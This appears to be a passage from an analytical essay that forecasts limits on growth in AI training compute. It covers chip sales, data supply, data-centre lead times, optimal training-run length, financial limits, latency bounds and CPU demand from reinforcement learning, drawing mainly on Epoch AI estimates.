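The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. It projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, limited by the supply of memory for the processors and by the advanced packaging that joins the two, and that newer chips would be faster. In the middle case, one company could use 100 million H100 equivalents for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

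Chip sales are on course to exceed that. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, some 13 million of them in that year. The table shows what this implies if one company can use 26 percent of the total for training, the share in the 2024 study:

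| Growth in yearly sales after 2025 | Total sold by the end of 2029 | Available for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | about 860 million | about 220 million |
| 1.5-fold | about 180 million | about 47 million |

Even the slower case provides more than twice the chips needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The totals include chips that may have worn out by then, but this hardly matters. Epoch AI points out that sales grow so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

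Manufacturers will have to build new capacity to keep up this growth. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they already use almost all the advanced packaging. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* shows, and memory has since become very scarce. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

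### Data

The study assumed that developers train each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of compute. Since training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, this gives

largest run = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens. The study gives a very wide range because nobody knows how many tokens an image is worth, how much of the data is good enough to use, or how many times a model can usefully train on it.

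The choice of model could lower this limit. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They learn more from a given amount of compute, but they work best when trained on more tokens for each parameter they use. If the best ratio is six times higher, the same text supports a run only a sixth as large, or about 10²⁸ FLOP. Training on the same text about five times seems to work almost as well as training on five times as much new text, which would more than offset that reduction.

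Developers can also have models write training data. Epoch AI estimated that producing enough of it would roughly double the compute needed, if a program or another model can filter out the bad examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results, so the model produces much of its own training material. A shortage of text therefore seems less likely to stop growth in training compute than a shortage of power or chips.

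### Lead times

Even if every resource is available in principle, companies need time to build. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this would soon slow the growth of AI companies' computing capacity. Investors do not know how much a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they are likely to pay for a tenfold expansion and look at the returns before they pay for the next. Each tenfold step takes longer to build than the last:

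| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

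On average, a tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

A company can protect its training runs from such a slowdown for a while by giving them a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two. It also acknowledged that the effect on lead times might be only half as strong. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have all the money.

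So far, spending has sped up. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, as Epoch AI reported in November 2026. That is near the low end of the range in the table, though Epoch AI counts from the start of construction and so omits much of the planning. The argument has not yet been tested on new chip factories, which have the longest lead times, because AI companies can still get more chips from existing ones.

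### How long a run can usefully last

Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute, but a company that trains for too long ends up with an outdated model. Suppose it wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more training time, while starting later lets it use better chips and algorithms. If these improve together by a factor of G a year, a run of T years is worth T × G^(−T), which is greatest when

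T = 1 / ln G

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. Combined progress, G, is then 4.05-fold a year, and the best length for a training run, T, is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would drop below six months.

If the longest training runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they will reach this cap in about May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless companies add chips faster, which they could do by building larger clusters or combining several sites.

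The data centres now under construction suggest that a company would have to combine sites to keep its training runs on trend. Developers have so far done this only at a smaller scale. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In 100 days, using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, it could complete a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the trend for early 2027. According to Epoch AI, no site will be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. A run using all of them for the next nine months would reach 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a little over a third of the trend value by the time it finished. With 8-bit numbers, it might reach three quarters of the trend value.

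### When spending can no longer multiply

Some forecasters expect growth to fall sharply after about 2028 for financial reasons alone. Suppose one training system costs $25 billion in 2026, including its buildings, and the cost rises 2.35-fold a year. It would reach about $140 billion in 2028, which the largest companies might just afford, and $760 billion in 2030, which they could probably pay only if AI had become enormously profitable. If spending then stayed constant, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, perhaps 1.4-fold a year. Training systems may become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that gain at 1.4-fold a year would take almost 23 years.

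The companies' accounts partly support this argument. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that by the third quarter, five of the largest builders were on course to be investing more than their operations brought in. They can borrow the difference, but lenders will also want returns.

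The assumption of constant spending is too pessimistic if AI companies keep finding customers. If spending grew 10 percent a year, compute would grow 1.55-fold a year, and the 2,000-fold gain would take about 17 years. Stronger competition could also force NVIDIA to lower its margin. If that cut the cost of a training system by 60 percent, the same compute would arrive almost three years earlier, but this would be a one-time gain.

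Price-performance might also improve more slowly when spending levels off, because chip makers pay for research out of their sales, which now depend heavily on AI. Hardware progress is therefore a less secure source of growth than the forecast assumes.

### Do the growth rates fit together?

If training compute grows fivefold a year and the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold, the largest training run's share of all compute doubles every year. This trend cannot last, but two corrections affect how soon it must end.

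One correction is to exclude the growth that comes from longer training runs. Computing power per run then grows 3.6-fold a year, so the largest run's share grows only 1.43-fold a year.

The other correction is for the difference between sales and stock. Companies train on chips they already have, and the total stock tripled in 2025 because sales had surged earlier. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will fall to about 2.7-fold in 2026 and approach 2.5-fold after that. The surge also explains why an older estimate by Epoch AI gave growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chips take time to install, so of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million were already running.

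Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s in early 2025. If Grok 4's training occupied all of it, the run used just under 2 percent of the roughly 12 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the middle of that year. The largest run could keep growing on trend until it reached the 26 percent share assumed in the 2024 study. That would happen in mid-2029 if its share doubled every year, or in about spring 2030 if runs kept lengthening until 2027. After that, growth in the largest run would have to slow to the pace of chip sales unless chip sales sped up.

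Projecting whole companies' shares of the world's AI compute gives a similar date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew threefold, their share would rise from 20 to 80 percent in about five years. If the world's grew only 2.5-fold, their share would reach 80 percent in about three years, at the end of 2028.

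Serving customers takes the same chips as training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company that earns more by serving customers than by training may not give its next training run as many chips as the trend requires. Better software and chips relieve some of this pressure. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

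### What if hardware or spending stopped improving?

If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, training compute would grow 740-fold in four years. The table changes one rate at a time:

| Scenario | Growth in spending per year | Growth in price-performance per year | Growth in compute over four years | Share of trend value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 3.5-fold | 1.49-fold | 740-fold | 100% |
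| AI chips improve as slowly as PC cores | 3.5-fold | 1.07-fold | 197-fold | 27% |
| Price-performance freezes | 3.5-fold | none | 150-fold | 20% |
| Spending growth slows | 1.7-fold | 1.49-fold | 41-fold | 6% |
| Spending freezes | none | 1.49-fold | 4.9-fold | 0.7% |

If price-performance froze, compute would still grow 150-fold, and it would reach the trend's four-year value about 15 months late. If spending froze, compute would reach that value almost 13 years late. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment at roughly the 1.7-fold rate in the table, which would still leave training compute far below its trend.

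The scenarios treat spending and price-performance as independent, although companies might spend less if chips stopped improving. "Spending" here means the cost of a single training run. Holding spending on new chips constant would limit compute less than holding the cost of a run constant, because old chips keep working. If buyers spent as much in 2027 and 2028 as in 2026, and each dollar bought 49 percent more compute every year, the world's stock of AI compute would more than triple in those two years. A company could also move chips from other work to training, or run them for longer, up to the nine-month cap.

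### Where sequential speed limits training

More chips cannot speed up every part of a run. They can share the examples in a batch, but the next batch has to wait, because it uses the adjusted model. Within a batch, the data also has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Therefore

shortest possible run = number of batches × number of layers × shortest time per layer

Epoch AI took part of the last figure from experiments by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found a delay of about 4.5 microseconds for each multiplication of two tables of numbers on NVIDIA's A100 GPU. Sharing the result among eight GPUs in one server adds 9.2 microseconds. A typical layer needs four such multiplications in a row on the way forward, and the study counts four more on the way back, so each layer takes at least 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds.

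Training a model with 700 trillion parameters on 14 quadrillion tokens, in batches of 60 million tokens, would take 233 million steps and 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. To finish within nine months, the run could spend only a tenth of a second on each step, enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds each. A larger model would have more layers and need more steps, so it could not finish in time with any number of chips.

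Real clusters would reach the limit earlier, because thousands of chips must share the work on each layer and signals between servers take longer. With 400 microseconds per layer, the largest nine-month run falls to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond a critical size they add little to what the model learns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that this critical size grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. Epoch AI's range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP accounts for this growth.

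If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would enter this range at the end of 2030 and leave it in early 2033. Power, chips or money will probably slow growth before then. The limit is also less rigid than the one on CPU clock frequency. A delay of 4.5 microseconds lasts thousands of clock cycles, so engineers may be able to shorten it without a faster clock. They could also connect more chips directly or design models with fewer layers. But adding arithmetic units, the main way GPUs have improved, doesn't shorten the delay.

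### CPUs for agents and reinforcement learning

AI agents and reinforcement learning increase the work CPUs must do. When a model learns to program, for instance, it writes code, a CPU compiles and tests it, and the model reads the result and tries again. The 2024 study included CPUs in its power figure for each GPU but set no separate limit on their supply, and it came before this kind of training became common.

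By 2026, such work was growing fast. In October, Epoch AI reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. This suggests rising demand for CPUs but does not show that they have become a bottleneck, because the figure covers the models' work, not the CPU time it used.

A shortage of CPU throughput would be fairly easy to fix, because attempts at a task are independent of each other and a company can test thousands of them on thousands of ordinary cores. The company could then run short of CPUs for a time, as it can run short of memory, but single-thread performance would play no part in the shortage.

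Slow cores matter more for the time a single attempt takes. Suppose a model spends 80 minutes of an attempt generating text and 20 minutes waiting for tests that run on one core. Doubling the speed of the AI chips shortens the attempt from 100 minutes to 60, but even infinitely fast chips would leave the 20 minutes of waiting. The chips can work on other attempts in the meantime, but the developer still has to wait for the result before the model can learn from it. If cores improve by 5 to 10 percent a year, halving those 20 minutes will take 7 to 14 years. Developers can save time sooner by splitting the tests among several cores or choosing tasks with shorter tests.
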